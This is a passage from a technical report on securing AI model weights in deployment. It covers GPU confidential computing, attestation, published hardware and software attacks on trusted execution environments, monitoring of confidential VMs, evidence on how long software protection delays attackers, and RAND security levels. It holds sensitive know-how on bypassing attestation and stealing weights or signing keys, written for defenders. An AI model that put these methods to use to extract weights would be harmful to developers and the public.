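The hardware signs this result, and certificates from the manufacturer show that the signing key belongs to a genuine processor. The key broker from earlier sections compares the result with the values its owner has approved. The broker first sends a random number that the new report must contain, which stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The virtual machine also puts a newly created public key in the report. The broker encrypts the model key with this public key, so only that virtual machine can decrypt the model key.

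A valid attestation report shows that approved software started on genuine hardware, but that software may still have flaws. If the approved image contains a debugging service with a weak password, attestation will still succeed and the broker will release the key.

The model's owner also has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and sometimes the cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider must keep the attestation system's private key secret, because anyone with the key can forge reports.

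### One launch with a CPU and a GPU

An NVIDIA GPU can't provide confidential computing alone. It works with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and together they protect the weights from the encrypted file to HBM. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed how this works on the H100, a data-centre card from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. With a key broker added, a launch goes roughly as follows:

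1. The GPU starts in confidential mode. Its security processors check NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware, and a firewall closes the PCIe routes to a protected region of GPU memory.
2. The hypervisor starts the confidential virtual machine and gives it the GPU. The CPU assigns the virtual machine an encryption key and measures the software it starts with.
3. NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine agrees on a secret with the GPU. They derive 44 separate keys from it, for data, commands and error reports.
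4. A verifier inside the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the last certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid. It then compares the GPU's signed measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
5. The virtual machine sends the evidence about the CPU and the GPU to the key broker, which releases the model key.
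6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory. The driver encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read.
7. The GPU fetches the encrypted weights, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into its protected region. Its computing units can't access memory outside that region.

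The GPU check in step 4 is easy to skip. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, but the user can do this by hand without running the verifier. A model developer should therefore build the check into the approved image and have the broker require its result. The same notes describe a developer mode in which the GPU becomes ready automatically at startup. A GPU in this mode fails attestation, so a broker that requires GPU evidence won't release a key to it.

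Newer hardware can do without the bounce buffer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a direct connection that encrypts data as it crosses PCIe. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the model key. The CPU would then pass on encrypted weights without being able to read them, so their secrecy would no longer depend on the CPU's isolation.

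### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues tested what a hostile host can learn from an H100 in confidential mode. They read all 16 MB of the address range through which a host normally controls the card. The share of reads that returned data fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of these locations are for, and the researchers asked it to explain why the locations need to stay accessible.

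The bounce buffers leaked more, because the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not the headers. The host can therefore follow the sequence of commands, and could change the headers to repeat, reorder or drop commands. Transfer times also give some information about transfer sizes. None of this exposed the weights. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

The weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on GPUs. Most of the relevant code is closed, and the researchers listed both the secrecy and the integrity of this path as unknown. Their reasoned guess is that CUDA encrypts large transfers properly, which is plausible because the design would otherwise have little purpose. But outsiders have checked this path less thoroughly than the others, even though it matters most for weight theft.

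### Whether HBM is encrypted

Published accounts disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts the weights in HBM. Jain and colleagues, who designed CloakLM, write that both Hopper and the newer Blackwell GPUs control access to HBM but leave its contents in plaintext. Gu and colleagues agree that the weights must be in plaintext in the H100's memory.

Two other papers describe Blackwell differently. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, state that the H100 leaves HBM unprotected but that Blackwell's B100 encrypts it, although they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory on the B200. But they measured speed and did not audit security. Their detailed list of what confidential mode encrypts includes PCIe transfers, commands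 and traffic between GPUs but omits HBM.

NVIDIA states in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts data on the way to its external memory chips, but it doesn't state this for any other Blackwell card. The entry for the B200 is otherwise almost identical.

| GPU and mode | Link between CPU and GPU | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one GPU | Encrypted | Not used | Plaintext behind a firewall |
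| Hopper, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Plaintext behind a firewall |
| B200 | Encrypted | Encrypted in the 2026 tests | Probably plaintext; accounts conflict |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | Not used | Encrypted |

The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA encrypts memory when its chips are separate from the GPU on the circuit board, because someone could attach a probe between them. HBM is in the same package as the GPU, so it is much harder to reach. But an omission from release notes is weak evidence, and a model developer who depends on the answer needs written confirmation from NVIDIA.

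Encrypting GPU memory does not protect against software attacks. The GPU decrypts whatever it reads, so any program with permission to read the weights still gets plaintext. Encryption would help only against someone who reads the memory chips directly. With high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that means opening the GPU package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the GPU.

The unencrypted links between Hopper GPUs are a clearer weakness. A large model spread over eight of these GPUs constantly sends intermediate results over the links. These results are mostly derived from users' data, but weights can cross the links too if the serving software moves them between GPUs.

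### What isolation costs

Confidential mode slows communication with a GPU but hardly affects its calculations. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on the same B200 server with confidential computing on and off. They work at Confidential.ai, a company that probably benefits from low overhead figures, but they describe the configurations in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

| Hardware and workload | Throughput lost | Measured by |
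|---|---|---|
| H100, language model inference | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One B200, patched serving software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, model with 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, same model | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, standard serving software in an unfavourable mode | About 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

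Most of the slowdown in the worst inference case comes from the commands the CPU sends to give the GPU work. Each command has to cross an encrypted channel, which raises the time to submit one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that submits about 181 commands for each step of text generation. Confidential mode made it 2.41 times slower. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, confidential mode made it only 4% slower.

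The other main source of slowdown is encrypting traffic between GPUs. The slowdown grows with the amount of data the GPUs exchange, so spreading a model over more GPUs than it needs makes it worse. Training slows down more because it requires GPUs to exchange a lot of data.

The weights cross PCIe at about 10 GB per second, because the software encrypts the data for each GPU on a single processor core. A 16 GB model takes less than two seconds to transfer, and filling a B200's 183 GB takes about 18 seconds. The transfer happens once per launch, so the delay matters little for a service that runs for weeks.

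NVIDIA reports minimal overhead on Blackwell in its own tests with the model Qwen 3.5, and Asad and Grunseid's results for well-configured servers are consistent with that claim. In its marketing, NVIDIA also promises nearly the speed of unencrypted operation for its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, which puts 72 GPUs in a single protected domain.

A model can also run without a GPU, so that the weights never leave the CPU's encrypted memory. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 this way, and TDX reduced throughput by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with the same processor without virtualisation. The loss rose to between 12% and 24% when the model was spread across two processors, because data moving between them also needs encryption. CPUs are far slower than data-centre GPUs for large models, so this approach suits small models or light use.

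Confidential mode also removes some functions. According to NVIDIA's release notes, it is incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. This incompatibility closes one route for remote theft but complicates services that move data between GPUs in different servers. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tools stop recording GPU activity, and that precise GPU timing is deliberately unreliable to avoid leaks. Engineers who need these tools must use developer mode, so they should work with a copy of the service that doesn't contain valuable weights.

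### Phones

Arm TrustZone, which Thistle's design uses to protect keys, is already in most phones. But it divides the phone's resources in advance between the normal and secure worlds, and manufacturers give the secure world little. Moon, Kim and colleagues report in *ASGARD* that the secure world usually has 10 to 32 MB of memory and no access to the accelerator chips that run models quickly. An 8 GB language model is at least 250 times the size of that memory. The secure world also runs a specialised operating system, so accelerator drivers written for Android don't work there.

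At the NDSS security conference in 2025, Moon and colleagues presented a design that instead runs the model in an isolated virtual machine. It builds on protected KVM, a small trusted hypervisor that keeps Android's kernel out of the virtual machine's memory. Before the kernel can take back a page of that memory, the hypervisor erases it.

The design then gives the virtual machine direct control of the accelerator. The accelerator reads memory by DMA, so the hypervisor also restricts which addresses the accelerator and other devices can reach. The virtual machine runs a normal operating system and can use the manufacturer's driver unchanged. Moon and colleagues cut the virtual machine's image to 17.4 MB to reduce the code that could contain a flaw.

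Speed was a problem at first because the accelerator interrupts the processor whenever it reaches an operation it doesn't support. Android handles interrupts, so each one takes the processor out of the protected virtual machine and back. The researchers rearranged one object-detection model's calculations to reduce these exits from 13 to 2. The protected model then ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected version, which was the best result in their tests. They tested common models for detecting objects and understanding text, not large language models.

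The design protects against an attacker who controls Android's kernel, so it would have blocked the extraction methods that worked on apps in earlier studies. It does not protect against attackers who tamper with the hardware, and it relies on the trusted hypervisor and all the software in TrustZone's secure world. A phone owner who can replace the hypervisor at startup can read the model, so the developer still needs attestation before releasing the key.

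### Windows PCs

Windows has enclaves built on Virtualization-Based Security, one of the protections that players had to turn off to bypass Denuvo. Virtualization-Based Security uses Microsoft's hypervisor to run a small secure kernel next to the ordinary Windows kernel and keep their memory separate. A developer puts sensitive code in a specially signed library, which the app loads into an enclave. Administrators and the ordinary kernel can't read the enclave's memory.

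An enclave can call only a limited set of system functions and has no direct access to the graphics card. It can hold the model key and decrypt the file, but the weights have to leave the enclave before the graphics card can use them. A small model could run entirely inside the enclave, on the CPU.

A PC's owner can turn off Virtualization-Based Security or replace the hypervisor, so a remote server should request evidence from the PC's security chip about how the machine started, and withhold the key if the evidence is wrong. Intel's SGX doesn't depend on a trusted hypervisor, but Intel dropped it from new consumer processors in 2021.

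### Attacks with software on the host

Software-only attacks are particularly dangerous in a data centre because someone who has broken into the host over the network can carry them out without physical access to the machine. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies since 2022 that found security flaws in SEV-SNP and four that found flaws in TDX.

Heckler, published in 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich, exploited the fact that the hypervisor normally delivers interrupts to a virtual machine. The researchers sent false interrupts at chosen moments to make programs inside the virtual machine skip login checks. The attack worked on both TDX and SEV-SNP, and Linux developers responded by changing how the guest's kernel handles such interrupts.

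RMPocalypse, from the same university in 2025, targeted AMD's page-ownership table. The table protects virtual machines' memory, but it can't protect itself until AMD's security processor has finished setting it up. The attack overwrote 8 bytes of the table during this gap, which was enough to undo the isolation. AMD confirmed that the flaw affected its third-, fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC server processors and issued firmware fixes.

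Fabricked, published in April 2026, also breaks SEV-SNP with software alone. It misconfigures Infinity Fabric, the network inside AMD's processors that carries requests to memory. This lets the attacker, among other things, turn on a virtual machine's debug mode after attestation.

Debug mode, which is intended for developers, lets the hypervisor ask AMD's security processor to decrypt the virtual machine's pages. The owner chooses at launch whether to allow it, and the attestation report includes that choice, so a key broker can reject any virtual machine that permits debugging. With Fabricked, the report correctly shows that debugging is off and the broker releases the key, but the attacker then turns debugging on and reads the memory.

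The attacker can also reach the GPU this way, because the driver inside the virtual machine holds the keys it shares with the GPU and may copy data back from HBM. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. Erasing the weights from main memory after startup would therefore delay the theft but not prevent it.

Firmware updates can fix many flaws of this kind, but a host operator who wants to steal the weights won't install them voluntarily. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so the broker can refuse to send keys to machines that lack the fix. The broker needs new rules each time researchers publish another attack on TEEs, as they did with DDRop in September 2026. A server that received its key before the update keeps its weights in memory until someone restarts it.

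### Attacks on the memory bus

In October 2025, three teams showed that someone with brief access to a server's memory slots could cheaply defeat its hardware isolation. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Equipment | What it broke | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50; DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and changing SGX memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
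| WireTap | Under $1,000; DDR4 memory | Intel SGX | Theft of the attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000; DDR5 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of attestation and other signing keys |

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to change addresses on their way to the memory chips. The interposer leaves addresses unchanged while the machine starts, so it passes the startup checks. Later it redirects requests for protected memory to a location the attacker can access. BadRAM, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, used memory modules that reported a false size. AMD added a startup check to stop BadRAM, but that check doesn't detect an interposer that starts interfering later.

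WireTap and TEE.fail, led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only record traffic. They exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext *c* depends on the key *K*, the address *a* and the plaintext *p*:

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *p*)

The formula has no input that changes between writes, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the bus both times. An observer can recognise these repeated values without decrypting anything. A counter that changed with every write would prevent this, but the processor would need to store and check a counter for each piece of memory, which takes space and time. Manufacturers left the counter out so they could encrypt hundreds of gigabytes at nearly full speed.

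Repeated ciphertexts are enough to steal some signing keys. Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, which needs a new secret number *k* for every signature. For a message with hash *h*, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

Here *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Someone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate *d*, because everything else is public:

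*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*

The signing program performs a series of steps that depend on *k*, and the pattern of repeated ciphertexts reveals which steps it took.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than one stolen model. With it, an attacker can sign a false report that approved software is running on a genuine processor, and then receive the model key on an ordinary computer with no isolation. He can get the attestation key by taking apart any machine whose processor the broker accepts, including one he bought himself, so he doesn't need access to the machine that was supposed to run the model.

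TEE.fail also bypassed NVIDIA's attestation. An attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU didn't prove which virtual machine the GPU was attached to, so an attacker could present a report from a genuine GPU while running the model elsewhere. The attack didn't require reading the GPU's HBM, which an interposer on main memory can't reach.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks on the memory bus. A firmware update can't easily change how the processor encrypts memory, so these weaknesses will probably last as long as the affected servers stay in use. The manufacturers can revoke an attestation key if they learn it was stolen, but a careful thief would try to avoid detection by using it rarely.

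A key broker can reduce the risk by accepting only processors that the developer knows are in guarded buildings, rather than every genuine processor. A key stolen from a machine bought second-hand is then useless. The attacker would have to open one of the approved servers, which requires an insider or a break-in.

This doesn't help when the model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer controls both the building and the approved server. RAND's 2024 report calls for confidential computing with protection against physical attacks at its two highest security levels, which current server products don't guarantee. A developer who sends weights to a customer it distrusts would also need measures such as sealed enclosures that erase the key when opened.

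### Restoring the owner's view

The isolation that stops the host from spying on a virtual machine also stops the machine's owner from monitoring it from outside. If an intruder installs a rootkit in a confidential virtual machine and starts copying weights, the hypervisor can't scan for the rootkit, and tools inside the virtual machine depend on the kernel that the intruder controls.

An earlier system, 00SEVen, solved part of this problem for AMD processors. SEV-SNP can divide a virtual machine into privilege levels, and 00SEVen places a monitoring program at the highest level, where the guest's kernel can't alter it. Arm's CCA has no such levels. RealmEye, which Qu and colleagues published in August 2026, puts the monitor in the small trusted program that manages all confidential virtual machines on an Arm processor. That program already has access to their memory and registers, so the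 owner doesn't have to trust an additional layer, but the monitor adds code to a program that has to be free of flaws.

The owner sends a request from a remote computer, and the hypervisor passes it to the monitor. The monitor examines the virtual machine's memory and sends an encrypted result back through the hypervisor. The hypervisor can't read the result, but it could detect the request and signal a rootkit to restore the kernel's normal state before the inspection. RealmEye therefore has a second mode in which the monitor schedules its own scans and the hypervisor can't detect when they run.

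Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye with Diamorphine, a real Linux rootkit, which hid a process from the usual tools by intercepting system calls. RealmEye found the process in the kernel's own list and also detected the two altered entries in the system call table. It raised no false alarms on a clean kernel in these tests.

A process hidden by Diamorphine is fairly easy to detect because it stays in the kernel's main list. A rootkit that removed the process from that list, as some Windows rootkits do, would escape this check. RealmEye can read any of the virtual machine's memory, so someone could add a more thorough scan, but the paper doesn't test one.

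All the tests ran in a simulator, since there is no commercial CCA hardware. The simulator doesn't model the processor's caches, so its figures don't show how long the scans would take on a real machine. Walking through a list of 50 processes took about 1.2 million simulated cycles, while searching for and checking the system call table took 192 million. An owner could probably run the first check often and the second only occasionally.

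Owners can't add RealmEye themselves, because whoever supplies the processor's trusted software would have to include it. Attestation would then have to cover the modified software, so that owners could distinguish it from a version that sends the memory to someone else. Qu and colleagues found no public system of this kind for Intel's TDX. They think the same approach could work there in principle, since TDX also has a trusted module between the hypervisor and the virtual machine.

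## How much delay software protection has bought

Software protection can't keep a man-at-the-end attacker out forever. In *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks*, Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2017) therefore judge it by whether it delays an attack until the attack is no longer worthwhile. Evidence of how much delay it achieves comes from a few experiments with human attackers and from the market for pirated games and game cheats.

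### When an attack pays

Let *C* be the cost of an attack, *p* its chance of success, and *V*(*t*) what a copy of the weights is worth to the thief if he gets it after a delay *t*. On average, the attack pays if

*p* × *V*(*t*) > *C*

Protection can raise *C*, lower *p* or lengthen *t*. Suppose it forces a thief to employ ten specialists for 30 days at $1,000 each per day, a total of $300,000. If the weights are worth $78 million to the thief, which is RAND's figure for the cost of training GPT-4, the attack pays on average when its chance of success is above about 0.4%. If they are worth a tenth of that, the chance must be above about 4%. A criminal group with the $1 million budget that RAND gives for OC3 could afford this attack.

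Delay also lowers *V*(*t*). If the value of the weights halves every six months, which is also an assumption, a 30-day delay removes 11% of the value and a 12-week delay removes 27%. To remove 90%, the protection would have to hold for about 20 months.

The formula describes one attacker, but the developer loses once anyone succeeds. If ten attackers each have an independent 10% chance of getting the weights, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. One theft ends the protection, because the thief can then copy the weights for almost nothing and nobody has to incur *C* again.

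### Professional teams in the ASPIRE project

The most realistic experiment took place in ASPIRE, the European project whose testers attacked the self-debugging design. Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks*. Three companies each supplied an Android app with protected native code, and the apps had between about 6,500 and 340,000 lines of source code. Three teams of outside penetration testers and the companies' own analysts each worked full-time for 30 days. One team had to break a media player's copy protection, another to forge a licence key, and the third to generate valid one-time passwords.

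Each company's experts chose the combination of protections they thought most effective for their app. Ceccato and colleagues list three to six kinds per app, while De Sutter and colleagues count seven to nine in the same apps, probably because they divide the protections more finely.

The researchers asked how much time each activity took, but none of the teams reported this, and the security companies didn't allow screen recording. The experiment therefore can't show how many days any one protection added, though it does show how experts decided where to spend their time.

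The teams kept estimating how much work each route would take, and often dropped those that looked too laborious, such as reverse engineering the whole program by hand. They preferred working around a protection to undoing it. The team attacking the password app used an emulator and a custom kernel to falsify the system calls that the anti-debugging protection relied on. It also bypassed the encryption of some code by intercepting the code after the app had decrypted it. A thief who copies weights after the loader has decrypted them bypasses their encryption in the same way.

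One team's core dump of the media player seemed to lack part of the process's memory. The team began to doubt its tool and changed its strategy, so it lost at least some time. Ordinary technical trouble slowed the teams too. In one report, a team complained about limits on network access and file size on the test devices. Such limits would probably hinder someone copying 16 GB of weights more than someone copying a key.

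Ceccato and colleagues conclude that the effort an attacker expects matters even more than a protection's actual strength, and that developers should include even weak measures if they add to that expected effort. This is good advice against an attacker who could easily pick another target. It is less useful against a state that wants one company's weights, and useless if reading the weights from memory still looks easy.

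### One amateur and eight small programs

ASPIRE also published eight small programs, each of which checked whether the user had entered a secret 64-character string. It offered €200 to the first person to extract the secret from each program. One amateur broke five of them, and nobody won the prize for the other three.

| Program | Main protections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anti-debugging; a server supplies part of the code and data | Unbroken |
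| 2 | Disguised data | Broken |
| 3 | Disguised data; anti-debugging | Broken |
| 4 | Main function rewritten for a custom interpreter | Broken |
| 5 | White-box cryptography; anti-debugging | Broken |
| 6 | A server checks for tampering and supplies part of the code | Unbroken |
| 7 | Tangled program structure; anti-debugging | Broken |
| 8 | A server checks the secret, one character at a time | Unbroken |

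All eight programs also had obfuscated control flow and checks for altered code. Three of the five broken programs had anti-debugging, and the first to be broken was the one with white-box cryptography. The winner reverse engineered software as a hobby, used publicly available tools, and had little experience with Linux or ARM processors. The winner overrode some of the code checks, and in other places set breakpoints after a check had run and read off the expected result.

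All three unbroken programs relied on a server. This seems to favour protections that keep something off the attacker's machine, but technical trouble and a small prize may explain the result equally well. The eighth program doesn't look hard to break in theory. Its server confirmed each character separately, and each character was a letter or a digit, so an attacker needed at most 3,968 guesses (62 for each of the 64 characters), though the server may have limited guessing. The winner also reported a problem in a networking library and blamed it on their own device.

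For an AI model, the closest equivalent of the eighth program is a service that runs on the developer's own servers and sends customers only the answers, so they have no weights to extract. A developer who must deliver the weights doesn't have that option.

The organisers gave every participant different secrets, so a published solution wouldn't have helped anyone else. But copies of a model normally contain the same weights.

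The professionals tried to build automated attacks they could repeat reliably, while the amateur tried many manual steps and kept the effort low. Someone stealing model weights needs to succeed only once, so they can use the amateur's manual approach.

### How rarely researchers measure delay

ASPIRE stands out partly because there are so few other experiments. De Sutter and colleagues counted how researchers evaluated obfuscation and related protections in papers published up to 2022:

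| What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers examined | 571 |
| Papers that tested people on protected software | 20 (a separate list has 21) |
| Experiments with professional security experts | 3 |
| Experiments that lasted at least one working day | 4, reported in 5 papers |
| Experiments that layered more than two protections | 3 |
| Papers that built a protection for legitimate software | 248 |
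| Of those 248, papers that measured its cost, such as slowdown | 197 (79%) |
| Of those 248, papers that didn't measure its strength at all | 92 (37%) |

Only the ASPIRE experiment had professional attackers, several layers of protection and more than a day's work. Most of the others used students, and sessions typically lasted one to four hours. De Sutter and colleagues consider it an open question whether such results apply to real attacks. A student's failure to understand a program in two hours is weak evidence that a team with a month would also fail.

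Makers of commercial tools recommend combining protections, but researchers seldom test combinations. About 72% of the papers on legitimate software used three protections or fewer, and mostly applied them to different test programs to compare them. A developer who adds an anti-debugging check to an obfuscated model loader therefore can't look up how much longer the combination would delay an attacker. The delay could exceed the sum of the delays from each protection alone, because the obfuscation hides the check. It could also be zero, if the attacker reads memory from the kernel and bypasses both.

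The test programs were often unrealistic as well. Of the 305 papers on legitimate software that used test programs, 159 included toy programs, such as a sorting routine, and 90 used nothing else. The survey also found ten papers that proposed hardware-based protections and none that attacked them, though it left out work on white-box cryptography and on protections meant only to detect tampering.

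Protection vendors probably know more than they publish. Canavese, Regano and colleagues (2020) report in *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* that most vendors' licences forbid customers to publish the results of reverse engineering or penetration tests on the products. They also found no peer-reviewed analysis of the white-box ciphers sold by the big vendors. A model developer buying such a product should ask for the right to commission its own tests, and for the time each attack took.

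### Crack times for Denuvo games

Games provide the clearest record of delay because players note when a game comes out and when pirates release a working copy. Before 2026, the delay from Denuvo's protection varied widely. Pirates took more than six months to crack *Rise of the Tomb Raider* in 2016, but only five days to crack *Resident Evil 7* in January 2017.

According to TechSpot, the hypervisor bypass cut the delay to hours for new games such as *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert*, and people were also quickly bypassing the protection on older uncracked games. Removing Denuvo in the traditional way remained slow and difficult, as it was for *Doom: The Dark Ages*.

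Delays estimated from past attacks may not hold in the future. A buyer who looked at Denuvo's history in 2025 could reasonably have expected weeks or months of protection for a new game. One new method then shortened the delay for nearly every protected game at about the same time, including games already on sale.

A few weeks of protection can be worth a lot to a publisher. William Volckmann estimated in 2024, from data on 86 games, that a crack in the first week cost a Denuvo game about 20% of its total revenue on average, while a crack after 12 weeks cost almost nothing. The hypervisor bypass may do less damage than an ordinary crack that appears equally early, because players have to turn off much of Windows' security to use it.

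Model weights don't fit this pattern well. A model earns money for as long as customers use it, and a competitor or a foreign state may still want the weights a year later. If the model has dangerous capabilities, a thief could still do harm with it after its sales end.

### Anti-cheat strength and the price of cheats

Players who cheat at online games use programs that read or change the game's memory, for instance to see opponents through walls. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared the defences of 11 popular shooting games with the market for cheats. They ran 14 tests on each game, such as attaching a debugger, injecting code and loading a vulnerable driver, and ranked the games by how well they blocked or punished each attempt. They also collected cheat prices from 21 websites and tracked for 37 days whether the cheats on nine sites were working.

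Cheats for better-defended games cost more. The correlation between a game's defensive strength and the average price of its cheats was 0.948, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The number of players had almost no correlation with price. Cheats for better-defended games also worked less of the time, with a correlation of −0.765. Those for *Valorant*, which had the strongest defences, worked 50% of the time on average, compared with 98% for *Battlefield 1*, which had the weakest.

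This is the best evidence here that stronger software protection raises attackers' costs in practice. But the sample is only eleven games. If they were chosen at random, the true correlation with working time could be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9. Games also ranked higher for severe punishments, such as bans, so the ranking doesn't measure technical strength alone.

The defences didn't stop cheating. Collins and colleagues found cheats on sale for every game, at $10 to $240 a month. For every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, at least one of the cheats they tracked worked throughout the 37 days. Someone stealing model weights needs only one tool to work once, so an average working time of 50% would hardly matter to them, though it is a nuisance for a customer who has bought one particular cheat.

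The prices also understate the cost of developing an attack, because sellers spread that cost over many customers. One site sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months. Someone who builds a tool to steal one company's weights may have to pay the whole cost alone, although they could sell the tool to other thieves if it works on a common inference engine.

The biggest difference is who controls the machine. Collins and colleagues assume that the cheater runs an unaltered copy of Windows without kernel privileges, since sellers can't expect customers to modify their operating system. Most of the leading defences run in the kernel, with more privilege than the cheat. On a customer's server, the model's protection usually runs as an ordinary program, and the administrator can change the kernel beneath it. The results therefore apply best to malware or an ordinary user trying to read a model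 on a well-maintained PC.

Even the assumption about cheaters may be out of date. Collins and colleagues thought virtual machines were impractical for cheating because games need fast graphics cards, but the Denuvo bypass has since got around that problem. Tens of thousands of people already pay for cheats every month.

### Language models and the cost of labour

All these estimates of delay depend on how long people take to understand a program, and language models now do part of that work. In the CREBench tests described earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 39.6% of the hardest programs, less than half the human experts' rate.

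A thief can try the model first and hire people only if it fails. If the model costs *C*ₘ to run and succeeds with probability *p*ₘ, and a human team costs *C*ₕ, the expected cost is

*C*ₘ + (1 − *p*ₘ) × *C*ₕ

If the model's attempts cost $500 and succeed 39.6% of the time, trying them before hiring the team that costs $300,000 lowers the expected cost to about $182,000. Trying the model first would pay for itself even if it succeeded in only one of 600 attacks. The thief can also easily tell whether an attempt has worked, because a correct key decrypts the file and complete weights produce sensible answers. The thief can therefore run many attempts in parallel and ignore the failures.

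The 39.6% is only a rough guide to an attack on a commercially protected loader. The model presumably solved the easier programs, which people would also have solved faster, so the actual time saved could be smaller.

Language models could save even more time on the preparation that occupied the ASPIRE professionals. The teams moved tools to new devices, extended them, and wrote small programs to run a protected function on its own. Ceccato and colleagues note that building a new tool from scratch could take so much effort that attackers did it only when nothing else worked. Much of this work is ordinary programming, which language models do well. If it comes to take little effort, attackers will have less reason to abandon an approach because it looks laborious, and weak protections will deter fewer of them.

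More people may also attempt attacks if AI gives novices the offensive skills that Sperisen and colleagues describe. Suppose 100 novices, each with a 1% chance of success, join the ten attackers from the earlier example. The chance that at least one person gets the weights rises from 65% to 87%, although no individual attack has become much more likely to succeed.

Some delays don't depend on how quickly an attacker can analyse the program. If a server has erased its key, the attacker may have to wait for the next restart. If a key broker releases a key only after a member of staff has approved the launch, an attack run by a language model is delayed as long as one run by a person.

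## Combining protections: security levels, egress limits and monitoring

Combining imperfect protections helps only if the same event doesn't defeat them all. Suppose a model server runs four checks for debuggers and each misses half of all attacks. If the checks fail independently, an attack gets past all four with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But if an attacker who controls the kernel can defeat all four at once, the combined checks are no more reliable than the protections that keep attackers out of the kernel.

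Let *c* be the chance that an attacker gains control of the kernel, *m* the share of other attacks that each check misses, and *n* the number of checks. The chance that an attack gets past everything is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ⁿ

With *c* at 20% and the four checks above, that chance is 25%. Adding four more checks lowers it only to 20.3%. Halving *c* instead, while keeping the original four checks, lowers it to 15.6%, so a defender in this position should work on the kernel first.

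Checks for a debugger can also fail together when the kernel has not been compromised. One debugger plug-in may defeat several checks that query the operating system, and a thief who reads memory without a debugger evades them all.

### One stack, layer by layer

Consider a model server in a confidential virtual machine, with most of the protections from earlier sections and two outside the machine.

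| Layer | Does control of the virtual machine's kernel defeat it? | What else defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugger check | Yes | Reading memory without a debugger |
| Code check | Yes | Reading memory without changing code |
| Yama's mode 3 | Yes | Crash dumps and snapshots |
| Scrambled pages in GPU memory | Yes | Possibly, sorting the pages by their contents |
| Confidential virtual machine | Yes, because it shuts out only the host | Processor flaws; a device on the memory bus |
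| Key erased after startup | No, but the weights are still there | Copying the weights instead |
| Egress limit in separate network hardware | No | An exit without a limit; stolen storage |
| Alerts kept on another machine | Partly, because the kernel can stop sending them | Actions that trigger no alert |

Control of that kernel defeats five of the eight layers. The stack therefore presents a thief with roughly three obstacles: reaching the kernel, getting the weights out of the building and avoiding notice while doing so. The confidential virtual machine does add a layer against the host's operator.

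RAND's 2024 report counts a security layer as independent only if the defender believes it would remain secure after every other layer had failed completely. Testers should attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the system. By RAND's definition, the debugger check, the code check and Yama count as one layer at most.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match its five categories of attacker. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

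| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main requirements around weights in use | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access only for relevant groups of staff; a log of who accessed the weights | None specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional attacks | Weights only on servers; hardware security keys for staff; an outside penetration test | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime groups and insiders | Dedicated machines; interfaces that make copying hard; automated detection of unusual activity | 2 |
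| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Confidential computing; hardware limits on all outgoing data; single-purpose hardware at every outside connection | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or weights sealed inside a special device; nobody works alone | 8 |

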